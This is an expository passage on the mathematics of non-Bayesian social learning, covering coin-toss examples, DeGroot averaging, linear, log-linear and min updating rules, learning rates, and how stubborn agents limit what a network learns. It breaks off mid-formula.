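# Non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents

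## What the agents know, whom they hear and what makes one stubborn

Non-Bayesian social learning is a family of mathematical models of how a group of agents learns which of several possible states of the world is true. Each agent keeps receiving its own noisy evidence and also hears what some of the others currently believe. Bayes' rule is the exact method for revising beliefs in light of evidence, but it becomes extremely laborious in a network whose members all talk to one another. The agents therefore apply it only to their own evidence and mix in others' beliefs with a simple formula, usually some kind of average. Economists use the models to describe how consumers judge products or citizens judge policies. Engineers developed the same updates under the name of distributed hypothesis testing and, according to *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026), mainly ask how fast and how reliably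 the beliefs settle on the right answer.

A stubborn agent never changes its belief and influences others without being influenced by them. A regular agent updates its belief from its own evidence and from its neighbours. Some papers call stubborn agents bots, partisans, zealots or obdurate agents. In *Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents*, Vial and Subramanian (2019) use them to model social media accounts that spread fake news. The question throughout is how stubborn agents affect what regular agents learn.

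### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.6 or 0.4. The true probability is 0.6, but nobody knows this. Each round, Ann, Bob and Carol each toss the coin once in private, then tell one another how likely they think it is that the coin favours heads, without revealing the results of their tosses.

The two biases are the possible states, and 0.6 is the true state. All the agents know the possible states, and the models assume that the true state is among them. The result of a toss is a private signal. A signal's likelihood under a state is its probability if that state is true, so heads has likelihood 0.6 under the true state and 0.4 under the false one. An agent's belief consists of the probabilities it assigns to the states.

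Under Bayes' rule, Ann multiplies her probability for each state by the likelihood of what she saw in that state, then rescales the results to add up to one. If she starts at 0.5 and tosses heads, the products are 0.30 and 0.20, and her belief in the true state becomes 0.6. A second head raises it to 0.69, while a tail instead would return it to 0.5.

The arithmetic is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the belief in the true state divided by the belief in the false one. Even odds give zero. Each head adds ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405 and each tail subtracts the same amount, so Ann's log-odds are a running tally of heads minus tails. Since heads come up six times in ten, the average gain per toss is

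0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.2 × ln 1.5 = 0.081.

This number is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the true state from the false one. It measures how much evidence one signal gives on average. In general, it is the sum over all possible signals of the signal's likelihood under the true state times the logarithm of the ratio of its likelihood under the true state to its likelihood under the false one. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, Ann's log-odds are 8.1, or odds of about 3,300 to 1 in favor of the true state. An agent who tossed a fair coin instead would have a relative entropy of zero and would learn nothing from its own tosses.

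The group has learned when every regular agent's belief in the true state tends to 1.

### Who hears whom

A directed weighted graph shows who hears whom. An arrow from Bob to Ann means that Ann hears Bob, which makes Bob one of Ann's neighbours, whether or not he hears her. Each arrow has a weight, the share of attention that the listener gives to the speaker. A listener's weights, including the weight on its own opinion, add up to one. The weights need not reflect competence. In the model of *Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues, 2011), the most persuasive agents may well be the worst informed.

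A network is strongly connected when every agent can influence every other, directly or through a chain. Suppose Ann hears Bob, Bob hears Carol and Carol hears Ann. The result of Carol's toss affects Bob's belief and, a round later, Ann's, even if Ann doesn't know that Carol exists. If Carol stops listening to Ann, Carol's views still reach the other two, but nothing they see reaches her, so the network is no longer strongly connected. A stubborn agent has the same effect because, by definition, it listens to no one else. Most standard guarantees of learning assume a strongly connected network, so they do not cover networks that contain a stubborn agent.

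The second standard condition, collective distinguishability, requires that for every false state, at least one agent receives signals that can distinguish it from the true state. Jadbabaie and colleagues give the example of seven agents in a ring, with one true state and seven false ones. Agent 3 sees heads with probability 3/4 in false state 3 and with probability 1/16 in every other state, including the true one, so it can rule out only state 3. Each of the other six agents can likewise rule out only the false state with its own number. Together the seven can identify the true state, but none of them can do so alone. Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026) point out in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* that in practice the condition has to hold for every pair of states, because nobody knows in advance which state is true.

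The condition concerns what each agent can tell separately, so agents may fail to learn something that their combined signals would reveal. In another example from Jadbabaie and colleagues, two agents each see one coin, and the coins always match in one state and always differ in the other. Anyone who saw both coins would know the state after one round. But each coin alone is fair in both states, so neither agent's belief ever changes, and exchanging beliefs does not help.

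### Why the agents do not simply follow Bayes' rule

Ann tosses one head and moves her belief to 0.6. Bob and Carol have no tosses of their own that round, so when they hear her they also move to 0.6. Dan hears Bob and Carol but not Ann. If he treats them as two independent witnesses, he multiplies the odds of 1.5 by 1.5 and arrives at a belief of 0.69, as though there had been two heads. The correct belief is 0.6, because there was only one. To get this right, Dan has to know that both reports come from the same toss, which requires knowing who listens to whom.

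An agent is usually unsure about the network or the quality of other people's signals. Jadbabaie and colleagues point out that it would then need to update beliefs about these things as well as about the coin. Even if it knew the whole network, it would still have to work out everybody's private information from the changing opinions of a few neighbours.

*Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) proves how hard this reasoning is in a model with two states, where every agent receives at most one private signal and then announces, round after round, which state it finds likelier. The first two announcements are easy to compute. An agent first announces the state its own signal favours. It then infers its neighbours' signals from their announcements and adds up the log-likelihood ratios, as in the coin tally. From the third announcement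 on, the neighbours' statements are no longer independent of one another, and the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found an efficient general method. With more rounds it becomes PSPACE-hard, which complexity theorists believe is harder still. Approximation is no easier, because it is just as hard to tell whether a perfect reasoner would be nearly certain of one state or nearly certain of the other.

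These are worst-case results, and the proofs rely on networks built for the purpose. The theorem shows that no efficient method can be expected to work in every network, but Bayesian reasoning may still be feasible in some. Hązła and colleagues note that the computation is quick when signals are normally distributed and agents reveal their exact beliefs. Even where the calculation is feasible, people in ordinary networks probably do not attempt it.

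The usual replacement is an assumption called imperfect recall. Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2018), in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, define it as treating neighbours' current beliefs as a sufficient summary of everything the neighbours have seen, and ignoring how they came to hold those beliefs. Suppose Bob, who hears nobody, reports 0.60, then 0.69, then 0.60 again. A listener who remembers the sequence knows that the last toss was a tail. A listener with imperfect recall uses only the latest 0.60, which still leans towards the true state. This listener cannot separate new information from old, and so has no protection against counting one toss twice.

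Agents with imperfect recall still update on their own tosses exactly by Bayes' rule, so Vial and Subramanian suggest that "quasi-Bayesian" would be a more accurate name than "non-Bayesian", though the older name is still in use. Models differ in their updating rule, the formula by which an agent combines its signal with its neighbours' beliefs.

### DeGroot's averaging and the backward walk

The oldest and simplest of these formulas has no signals in it at all after the start. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974 that each agent repeatedly replace its opinion by a weighted average of the opinions it hears:

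xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to j's opinion. In the earlier ring of Ann, Bob and Carol, suppose each agent gives half the weight to its own opinion and half to that of the agent it hears. If their opinions start at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, they are 0.75, 0.45 and 0.6 after one round, and Ann's is 0.6 after two.

A random walk gives the same number. The walker starts at Ann and at each step moves to someone the current agent hears, or stays put, with probabilities equal to the current agent's weights. After two steps the walker is at Ann with probability 1/4, at Bob with 1/2 and at Carol with 1/4. Averaging the starting opinions with these probabilities gives 0.225 + 0.3 + 0.075 = 0.6. In any network, an agent's opinion after t rounds is the average starting opinion at the end of a t-step walk from that agent. This is a backward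 walk because it runs against the arrows, from listener to speaker, and so traces an opinion to its sources. Vial and Subramanian extend the method to agents who also receive a new signal in every round.

A stubborn agent puts all its weight on itself, so a walk that reaches one never leaves and can be treated as ending there. Much of the theory of stubborn agents concerns how likely the walk is to end at one of them, and how soon. With pure averaging and several stubborn agents, a lemma in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) gives each agent's final opinion as the average of the stubborn agents' opinions, weighted by the probability that the walk from that agent reaches each of them first.

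### Kinds of stubbornness

The word "stubborn" covers several rather different kinds of behaviour, and a theorem about one kind need not hold for another.

In the mildest case, the agent has a fixed belief short of certainty. Suppose Carol now reports a probability of 0.1 for the true state in every round. In log-odds this is −2.2, about what an honest agent would report after seeing five more tails than heads. Ann's own tosses offset that much in 27 rounds on average. But Carol repeats her report every round, and an agent with imperfect recall cannot tell that it has heard the same thing before. An agent can also hold a fixed belief without ill will. Jadbabaie and colleagues describe an agent whose signals carry no information and who hears nobody. Her belief never leaves its starting value, and a listener cannot tell her from an obstinate agent.

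An agent that rules out the true state gives it probability zero, or log-odds of minus infinity. Bayes' rule multiplies, so no run of heads can raise that probability. Most of the theory excludes such beliefs from the start. Oukaci and colleagues require every agent to give every state some positive probability, and *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning* (2026) likewise excludes the case in which an agent discards a hypothesis before seeing any evidence. Such certainty alone does not make an agent stubborn. Jadbabaie and colleagues give the example of a widely heard agent, something like a news channel, that begins by giving the truth probability zero but pays a little attention to the public. Because this agent averages its neighbours' beliefs into its own, the zero does not last. It would be permanent if the agent also ignored its neighbours.

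A third kind of stubborn agent claims more evidence every round, as the bots in Vial and Subramanian's model do. Each agent in the model keeps a count of heads and a count of tails, and estimates the coin's bias as heads divided by the total. Every round, a regular agent adds its own toss to its counts and then averages them with its neighbours' counts, which get a total weight η between 0 and 1. A bot always reports zero heads, so its estimate stays at 0, but its tails grow by 1 − η per round. With η = 0.5 and one tail at the start, it reports 51 tails after 100 rounds. Vial and Subramanian chose this growth rate because it makes the bot exactly as extreme as a regular agent could be if it tossed only tails. If the bot's count stayed fixed, it would soon claim less evidence than its listeners had.

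Finally, an agent may listen to others and yet stay partly attached to its first opinion. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, introduced this idea with a single degree of attachment for the whole group, and obtained DeGroot's averaging as a limiting case. The version now in common use, which Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026), in *Intransigence or compromise*, also adopt, gives every agent its own stubbornness sᵢ between 0 and 1:

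xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − sᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + sᵢ xᵢ(0)

With sᵢ = 0 this is DeGroot's formula, and with sᵢ = 1 the agent never moves. (Some papers use sᵢ for openness instead, so that 0 means fully stubborn.) Suppose Ann and Bob each hear only the other, with first opinions of 0.9 and 0.3 and a stubbornness of 0.2 each. In the first round Ann moves to 0.42 and Bob to 0.78, which reverses their order. Their opinions keep swinging up and down by a fifth less each round, until Ann settles at 0.63 and Bob at 0.57. Friedkin and Johnsen wanted one mechanism that could produce both conformity and conflict, including lasting disagreement of this sort.

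The backward walk also works for partly stubborn agents. In *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds* (2024), the walk stops at each agent it visits with a probability equal to that agent's stubbornness, and an agent's final opinion is the expected first opinion of the agent where its walk stops. Ann's walk stops at Ann with probability 5/9 and at Bob with probability 4/9, which again gives 0.63. We can also picture a partly stubborn agent as a regular agent that keeps hearing a stubborn copy of itself that never changes its first opinion. Only an agent with sᵢ = 1 is stubborn in the strict sense, but this picture adds one such agent to the network for every partly stubborn agent.

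## How a network learns the truth when every agent updates

When no agent is stubborn, all the agents become certain of the true state, even if they count the same toss many times, trust the worst-informed people and know nothing about most of the network. Most models use either the linear rule, which averages the agents' beliefs, or the log-linear rule, which averages their log-odds. The newer min rule takes the lowest belief instead of averaging. Agents learn the truth under much the same conditions with all three rules, but at very different speeds.

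### The linear rule

Jadbabaie and colleagues add a steady supply of signals to DeGroot's averaging. In each round an agent first updates its own belief on its new signal by Bayes' rule. It then averages the result with the beliefs that its neighbours held at the end of the previous round:

μᵢ(t+1) = wᵢᵢ · Bayes[μᵢ(t), new signal] + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ μⱼ(t)

Here μᵢ(t) is agent i's belief after round t, and the sum runs over i's neighbours. An agent's self-reliance, wᵢᵢ, is the weight it gives to its own updated belief. Suppose Ann gives half the weight to herself and half to Bob. Her belief in the true state starts at 0.5, and she tosses a head, which is evidence for that state and raises her belief to 0.6. Bob's last report was 0.3, so her new belief is 0.45, lower than before the toss.

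Such setbacks do not last. The main theorem, Proposition 3, guarantees that every agent's belief in the true state tends to 1, with probability one, under four conditions:

- The network is strongly connected.
- Every agent has positive self-reliance.
- At least one agent starts with a positive belief in the true state.
- Collective distinguishability holds.

If every agent had zero self-reliance, nobody would take in any signals and the rule would only mix the starting beliefs. The condition on starting beliefs is weak because averaging spreads a positive belief through the whole network within as many rounds as there are agents. Learning can fail if the network is not strongly connected. In the smallest counterexample, an agent whose signals reveal the truth never becomes certain of it, because she listens to someone whose beliefs never change. The theorem does not restrict the size of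 the weights or which agents are persuasive.

The proof follows the group's average belief in the true state, with each agent weighted by its centrality. An agent is central if central agents give it a lot of weight. The centralities vⱼ add up to one and satisfy vⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢ wᵢⱼ, and they equal the shares of time that a very long backward walk spends at each agent. Averaging among neighbours leaves this weighted average unchanged, so only new signals can move it, and on average they move it up. If Ann's belief is 0.5, a head raises it to 0.6 and a tail lowers it to 0.4. Heads come up six times in ten, so her expected belief after the toss is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The expected gain is zero only if she already forecasts her signals correctly or gives the true state zero probability.

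A quantity that cannot exceed 1 and never falls in expectation must converge, so its expected gains shrink to zero. A similar argument about the logarithms of the beliefs shows that belief in the true state does not drift to zero, so the gains must shrink because every agent comes to forecast its own signals correctly.

An agent can forecast the next toss correctly without having learned the coin's true bias. Suppose the bias could be 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and is in fact 0.6. An agent that split its belief equally between 0.4 and 0.8 would correctly give the next toss a 0.6 probability of heads, but it would give two heads in a row a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.36. Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that forecasts of longer runs must also become correct, so each agent's belief in any false state that its own signals can distinguish from the true one must go to zero.

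The last step deals with agents who cannot tell from their own signals that a state is false. Ann's new belief in that state includes a share of Bob's, so hers cannot tend to zero unless his does too. Bob's includes a share of Carol's, and so on. In a strongly connected network, if Ann's belief in the false state tends to zero, so does everyone else's.

Example 3 in the same paper applies the theorem to a network in which one agent, M, has almost all the influence over nearly everyone else. M is the news channel mentioned earlier, which at first gives the true state no chance, and its signals carry no information. Agent A, who reaches only her immediate neighbours, is the only one who begins with a positive belief in the true state, and agent S is the only one with informative signals. At first everyone moves towards M's view, including A and S. But because M gives a tiny weight ε to the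 public, A's belief and S's evidence eventually reach the whole network, including M. Proposition 3 guarantees this for any positive ε but does not establish how long it takes.

### The log-linear rule

The log-linear rule carries out the same two steps on log-odds. For any two states θ and θ′,

ln[μᵢ(θ)/μᵢ(θ′)] at t+1 = ln[ℓᵢ(s|θ)/ℓᵢ(s|θ′)] + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ln[μⱼ(θ)/μⱼ(θ′)] at t

where ℓᵢ(s|θ) is the likelihood of the agent's new signal s, and the sum now includes the agent itself. In Ann's case the head adds 0.405, her own even odds add nothing and half of Bob's log-odds of −0.847 takes away 0.424. She ends at −0.018, a belief of 0.495. She stays closer to the truth than under the linear rule because she counts the new toss in full and averages only the old beliefs.

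Molavi and colleagues derive this formula from imperfect recall and three other assumptions about behaviour. The names of the states must not matter. If a neighbour's belief in a state rises, the agent's own belief in that state must rise. The relative odds of two states must depend only on what the agent and its neighbours believe about those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). With at least three states, only log-linear rules, with any weights, meet all these assumptions. The main step of the proof uses the fact that an agent's log-odds for A against C are its log-odds for A against B plus those for B against C. The pooling function must preserve this addition, and the only continuous functions that do are weighted sums.

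The linear rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose Ann gives states A, B and C the probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, while Bob gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. Averaging their beliefs gives odds of A against B of 0.225 to 0.125, or 1.8. If both first ruled out C and rescaled, averaging would give 1.4. Log-linear pooling gives 1.41 either way. Molavi and colleagues show that the linear rule follows from a different requirement, that an agent's belief in a state depend only on what others believe about that state.

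They also show that in some networks, fully Bayesian agents follow a log-linear formula too, but one that uses the whole history of their neighbours' reports. This happens when each agent directly hears everyone whose information could reach it by two separate routes. Some of the weights on older reports may be negative, because a Bayesian agent subtracts evidence that it would otherwise count twice.

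Learning also requires that each agent's weights add up to one. If they add up to 1.5 and everyone's log-odds are 2, pooling alone raises the log-odds to 3 and then to 4.5 without any new evidence, so a few unlucky early tosses can make the group certain of the false state. If the weights add up to 0.9, the group loses a tenth of its accumulated evidence every round. With everyone tossing the coin, log-odds hover around 0.081/0.1 = 0.81, a belief of about 0.69, and nobody ever becomes certain.

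Molavi and colleagues prove that, under both the linear and the log-linear rule, everyone still learns the truth if attention to neighbours fades over time, as long as it fades more slowly than 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. If it fades much faster, agents who cannot tell the states apart on their own may remain uncertain forever, because they stop listening before enough evidence has reached them.

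### How fast the log-linear rule learns

The log-linear rule is easy to analyse because it only adds. Let x(t) be the list of all agents' log-odds for the true state against one false state, y(t) the evidence in their new signals, and W the table of weights. The rule becomes

x(t+1) = W x(t) + y(t+1)

Now take the average of both sides, weighted by centrality. Pooling does not change this average, so each round simply adds the weighted average of the new evidence. Agent i's signals contribute hᵢ per round in the long run, where hᵢ is its relative entropy. A signal also spreads to everybody within a few rounds, and repeated averaging evens out the weight that different agents give to it, so no agent falls behind the average by more than a vanishing amount per round. Every agent's log-odds therefore grow at the same rate:

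rate = Σᵢ vᵢ hᵢ

With several false states there is one such rate for each, and the slowest determines how soon an agent is sure of the truth.

The rate therefore depends on who holds the evidence as well as on how much there is. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol have centralities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only one of them can toss the coin. The rate is 0.049 per round if Ann tosses it and 0.008 if Carol does. Because the rate averages the agents' evidence rather than adding it up, their log-odds grow by only 0.081 per round if all three toss coins, the same as for a person tossing alone. A Bayesian who saw all the tosses would gain 0.243 per round.

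According to *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning* (Mitra, Richards and Sundaram, 2019), this average is only an upper limit for the linear rule. It gives an idea of how much a dominant agent like M can delay learning. If the network contains only M and S, and each gives S a weight of 1% and M a weight of 99%, S has a centrality of 0.01. If S tosses the coin, the rate is then at most 0.0008 per round. At that rate, belief in the false state takes about 5,700 rounds to fall from one half to 1%, compared with about 57 if S were alone.

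### The min rule

Mitra and colleagues designed the min rule to avoid this dilution. Each agent keeps two sets of beliefs. One is a private record πᵢ, which it updates by Bayes' rule on its own signals and never mixes with anyone's opinion. The other is the belief μᵢ that it reports to others. For each state, it takes the lowest value it can find and then rescales so that the results add up to one:

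μᵢ(θ) at t+1 ∝ min{ πᵢ(θ) at t+1, μᵢ(θ) at t, μⱼ(θ) at t for every neighbour j }

Suppose Bob has no coin, so his private record stays at 0.5 for each state, and his reported belief starts there too. Ann reports 0.8 for the true state and 0.2 for the false one. The lowest values for the two states are then 0.5 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.71 and 0.29. When Ann later reports 0.999 and 0.001, the lowest values are 0.5 and 0.001, and Bob's belief in the true state rises to 0.998, because one well-informed agent's doubt is enough to eliminate a state.

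The private records keep belief in the true state from collapsing too, even though the rule seems to spread one agent's doubt, after a run of bad luck, to everyone. Bayes' rule keeps each agent's private belief in the true state above some positive floor. Once the private records have settled, no agent's minimum for the true state can be lower than the lowest belief in that state found anywhere in the network, in private records or reports. The agent then divides by the total of its minimums, which is at most one because each minimum is no larger than the matching entry in its private record, and those entries add up to one. Dividing by this total cannot reduce a belief, so no agent's belief in the true state ever drops below that lowest belief.

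False states have no such protection. An informed agent's private belief in a false state falls exponentially at the rate of its own relative entropy, and its reported belief falls at least as fast. Its neighbours adopt the low value a round later, and their neighbours a round after that. A delay of a few rounds makes no difference to the long-run rate, so every agent rejects the false state at least as fast as the best-informed agent would alone:

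rate ≥ maxᵢ hᵢ

This bound does not depend on the network's size or layout, provided the network is strongly connected. In a fixed network, the rule also works without strong connection if every agent who cannot distinguish two states hears, directly or through a chain, from an agent who can. Mitra and colleagues also built a version that discards extreme reports to withstand agents who lie.

### Three agents and one coin

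Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol all hear one another and each gives all three beliefs, including their own, a weight of one third, so they are equally central. Only Ann has the coin, so her relative entropy is 0.081 and the others' is zero. The rate is 0.081/3 = 0.027 per round under the log-linear rule and at least 0.081 under the min rule. From even odds, belief in the false state falls to about 1% after roughly 170 rounds under the log-linear rule and 57 under the min rule.

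The linear rule's long-run rate here is about 0.001 per round, well below its upper limit of 0.027. The rate is low because Ann gives only a third of the weight to her own belief, which reflects her toss, and the rest to the beliefs of two people who have not seen it.

Mitra and colleagues ran a similar simulation with one informed agent, whose relative entropy is 0.087. With five agents, the log-linear rule's rate approached a fifth of that value, the linear rule's rate stayed below a fifth, and the min rule's rate reached the full 0.087. Doubling the group to ten halved the log-linear rule's rate and left the min rule's unchanged.

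*Performance Evaluation of Social Learning* argues that these rates are a poor measure of performance because they describe how fast confidence grows rather than how often an agent is right. Any agent can multiply its log-odds by a constant and make its belief in the false state vanish faster by the same factor, but it still favours the same state as before. In the three-agent case, Bob's log-odds under the log-linear rule are one third of Ann's tally from the previous rounds. If he tripled them, he would match the min rule's rate without having learned anything more. After 57 tosses, Ann's tally still favours the false state about six times in a hundred, and tripling does not change that.

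The same paper shows that the measure can also be higher when agents discard evidence. If every agent has a coin and Ann's is slightly more informative, the log-linear rate is highest when everyone ignores all the coins except Ann's. A better test is the probability that an agent favours the wrong state. With equal centralities and independent signals, this probability shrinks at the same exponential rate under the log-linear rule as it does for a Bayesian who sees all the data. With two states and normally distributed signals, however, the ratio of an agent's error probability to the Bayesian's tends to a constant that is usually above one and depends on the agent's network position and the starting beliefs. The min rule therefore has a real advantage when one agent holds nearly all the evidence and the others need to become confident quickly, but when many agents hold some evidence, a higher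 rate alone does not make it the better rule.

### Mixed and changing rules

All these results assume that everyone uses the same rule. In October 2026 Oukaci and colleagues proved that agents still learn when each uses a different rule and changes it over time, as long as the changes follow a schedule fixed in advance. Most of their conditions are familiar: a strongly connected network, attention that does not fade too fast, positive starting beliefs and collective distinguishability. They also assume that different agents' signals are independent, though they suspect that this assumption is unnecessary.

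The remaining condition concerns what the two groups of authors call logarithmic curvature. It measures whether a rule leans towards the neighbours who are most convinced of a state or towards those who doubt it most. A convenient family of rules pools beliefs as

(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ μⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and has curvature ρ. Setting ρ = 1 gives the linear rule, letting ρ approach 0 gives the log-linear rule, and ρ = −1 gives the harmonic rule, which takes the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. Molavi and colleagues had shown that a group using one fixed rule learns if the curvature lies between −1 and 1, and can fail outside that range. Oukaci and colleagues extend the guarantee to any mixture of rules within it. The min rule is what the family approaches as ρ falls towards minus infinity, far outside the safe range, and it depends on its separate private records to keep belief in the truth alive.

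Curvature has a large effect on speed. Suppose Ann's belief in the false state has fallen to one in a million while Bob's and Carol's are still at 1%, and all three have equal weight. The table shows the pooled belief before rescaling, and the long-run rate in the three-agent case if the agents gradually stop listening to one another, slowly enough that they still learn.

| Rule | Curvature | Pooled belief in the false state | Rate as attention fades |
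|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.0067 | 0 (slower than exponential) |
| Log-linear | 0 | 0.00046 | 0.027 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.000003 | at least 0.081 |

The zero in the table illustrates a result from Oukaci and colleagues, that a single uninformed agent can make the entire network learn more slowly than any exponential rate. Bob has no coin, so under the linear rule his belief in the false state can fall in one round by no more than the share of attention he gives to others, and that share shrinks to zero. Ann's new belief includes a share of Bob's, so hers can never be much smaller than his, however many tosses she has seen. Under the harmonic rule, everybody instead keeps up with the best-informed agent, as under the min rule.

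The result holds only if every agent uses a rule with positive curvature and attention to neighbours fades to zero. If attention stays constant, the theorem raises the speed limit by an allowance that depends on how much the agents listen to their neighbours. When two thirds of their attention goes to others, the allowance is at least 1.1 per round, far above any learning rate the coin could support, so the limit has no effect. Agents using the linear rule then learn exponentially fast despite Bob and Carol, though at a low rate.

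Oukaci and colleagues illustrate the benefit of changing rules with a simulated committee of two engineers, two economists and two managers. The engineers can detect technical flaws in a project, the economists can detect excessive costs, and the managers have weak evidence about both. In half of the scenarios, the members hold a meeting from round 10 on, during which they all use the harmonic rule. Doubt about the correct verdict then falls faster than without a meeting, and the gap widens over time. The meeting adds no evidence and helps only by letting each member defer to whoever knows most about each flaw.

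### Failures without a stubborn agent

A group can also go wrong when everybody is willing to learn, if its messages are faulty or its members misinterpret the evidence. Suppose people pass on individual tosses instead of beliefs, and share every tail but only half the heads, much as false news may travel more readily than true news. Out of 100 tosses of the true coin, 30 heads and 40 tails get through on average, and a listener who takes these for the full record drifts towards the false state. Random errors can also destroy information. If each person who relays a toss reports it wrongly one time in ten, a report that has passed through ten people is correct only about 55% of the time and carries almost no information. In the model of *Contagious Misinterpretations*, agents pool their beliefs and also their ideas of what each hypothesis predicts. These ideas converge on a common reading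 shaped by the most influential interpreters, and beliefs then settle on whichever hypothesis best fits the data under that reading. If influential people think that an effective vaccine keeps almost every vaccinated patient out of hospital, a vaccine that protects well but imperfectly will look like a failure, and the group can become unanimously certain that it does not work. The same process can correct a group that misreads its data if the most influential interpreters read the evidence correctly.

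## What one agent who never updates does under each updating rule

Suppose again that everybody reads the evidence correctly, and that only Carol is stubborn, meaning her belief never changes. Ann gives weight w to Carol's belief and 1 − w to her own, and she keeps tossing the coin, whose true probability of heads is 0.6 rather than 0.4. The outcome depends on the updating rule, on w, and on whether Carol gives the true state a small probability or zero.

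### Averaging without signals

DeGroot's formula includes no evidence that could offset Carol's influence on Ann. Each round, Ann's opinion moves a share w of the way towards Carol's, so the gap between them is multiplied by 1 − w. The gap halves about every 7 rounds with w = 0.1 and about every 69 with w = 0.01. Ann's opinion converges to Carol's for any positive w, which affects only how long this takes.

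If Carol is the only stubborn agent in a larger network, a backward walk from any agent who hears her, directly or through a chain, eventually ends at her. Everyone therefore ends up with her opinion. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* notes that the same happens with several stubborn agents who all agree. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) proves this consensus under weaker assumptions than earlier work. It also extends the result to a model in which each opinion is a random yes-or-no variable, where the probability that an agent differs from the stubborn one tends to zero.

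If stubborn agents disagree, the walk can end at agents with different opinions. Suppose Ann splits her attention equally between Bob and Carol, a stubborn agent who holds 0.1. Bob splits his between Ann and Dan, a second stubborn agent who holds 0.9. A walk from Ann goes straight to Carol half the time. Otherwise it goes to Bob, and from there to Ann or Dan with equal probability, so it reaches Carol before Dan with probability 2/3. Ann ends at 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.37 and Bob at 0.63, whatever they thought at the start. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010) models agents who meet in random pairs and whose opinions never settle. Each agent's long-run average opinion is still the average of the stubborn agents' opinions, weighted by the probability that the agent's walk reaches each of them first.

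### The linear rule: a cap on belief in the truth

Under the linear rule, Ann gets fresh evidence in every round, but she never becomes certain if she puts any weight on Carol's belief. The earlier counterexample from Jadbabaie and colleagues shows how far short of certainty she falls, even with the best possible signals. Ann's coin always lands heads in the true state and tails in the false one, so one toss tells her which state is true. Carol's coin behaves the same way in both states, so she continues to assign the true state her starting probability q.

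Each round, Ann's toss raises her belief to 1, and the averaging then takes part of it back:

belief in the true state = (1 − w) × 1 + w × q = 1 − w(1 − q)

With w = 0.1 and q = 0.1 this is 0.91. Ann sees conclusive evidence every round, but her belief always returns to 0.91. If she had ignored Carol, she would have known the truth after one toss. Ann's forecasts also stay wrong, because she gives heads a probability of 0.91 when it is certain, while Carol forecasts her own tosses perfectly despite knowing nothing about the state.

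The same expression is an upper limit on Ann's belief whatever her signals are, since Bayes' rule cannot raise a belief above 1. Carol also limits the beliefs of people who do not hear her. If Bob gives Ann a weight of v and hears nobody else, his belief cannot stay above 1 − vw(1 − q). With v = 0.5 and the same w and q, that limit is 0.955, even if his own signals are conclusive.

With the ordinary coin, Ann ends up much further from the truth than the cap suggests. A toss raises her belief in the true state by at most 0.0238 on average. The gain is largest when her belief is about 0.33 and vanishes as it approaches 0 or 1. Meanwhile, Carol pulls Ann's belief towards q by a share w of the distance. Over many rounds the gains and losses must balance, which means that Ann's average belief cannot exceed

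q + 0.0238 × (1 − w)/w

For w = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the limit is 0.31. Even though Ann tosses the coin forever, on average she still thinks the false state is more than twice as likely as the true one. At w = 0.01, the second limit is above 1, so only the cap of 0.991 applies.

### The linear rule when the stubborn agent is certain of a falsehood

If Carol gives the true state zero probability (q = 0), Ann's belief in the truth still cannot exceed 1 − w, but it can now fall to zero and stay there.

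To see when this happens, suppose Ann's belief in the true state is already tiny. Bayes' rule then multiplies it by almost exactly 1.5 after a head and by 1/1.5 after a tail. Averaging with Carol's zero multiplies it by 1 − w. The logarithm of Ann's belief therefore changes on average by

0.081 + ln(1 − w)

per round, where 0.081 is the coin's relative entropy. The sum is zero when w = 1 − e^(−0.081), or about 7.8%. If Ann gives Carol less weight than that, even the faintest belief in the truth grows again, so Ann never settles on the falsehood. She cannot settle on the truth either, because of the cap, nor anywhere in between, because every toss moves her. If she gives Carol more than 7.8%, her belief in the truth shrinks to nothing. It does so from any starting point, since a toss adds less to the logarithm when the belief is larger. At w = 0.1 the decline is slow, with a tenfold drop about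 every 95 rounds.

Below the threshold, the same arithmetic gives a lower bound on Ann's average belief in the true state. If her belief in that state is b, she expects heads with probability 0.4 + 0.2b. Each toss adds to ln b, on average, the relative entropy of the true coin with respect to this forecast, which is 0.081 when b is near zero and falls to zero as b approaches 1. Since ln b does not rise or fall forever, this gain must average −ln(1 − w), which is 0.051 at w = 0.05. The gain falls more steeply at low beliefs than at high ones, so Ann's average belief is at least 0.20, the belief at which the gain equals 0.051. The limit from the previous subsection implies that it is at most 0.45. With w = 0.01, her average belief is at least 0.65.

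Horstman, Melatos and Farokhi (2025), in *Discerning media bias within a network of political allies*, prove the general condition for a network. Their agents try to work out a newspaper's political bias, which they model as the bias of a coin, with one toss for each day's editorial. The stubborn agents are partisans who are all certain of the same false bias. The regular agents cannot settle on that falsehood if

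D > −ln ρ(W)

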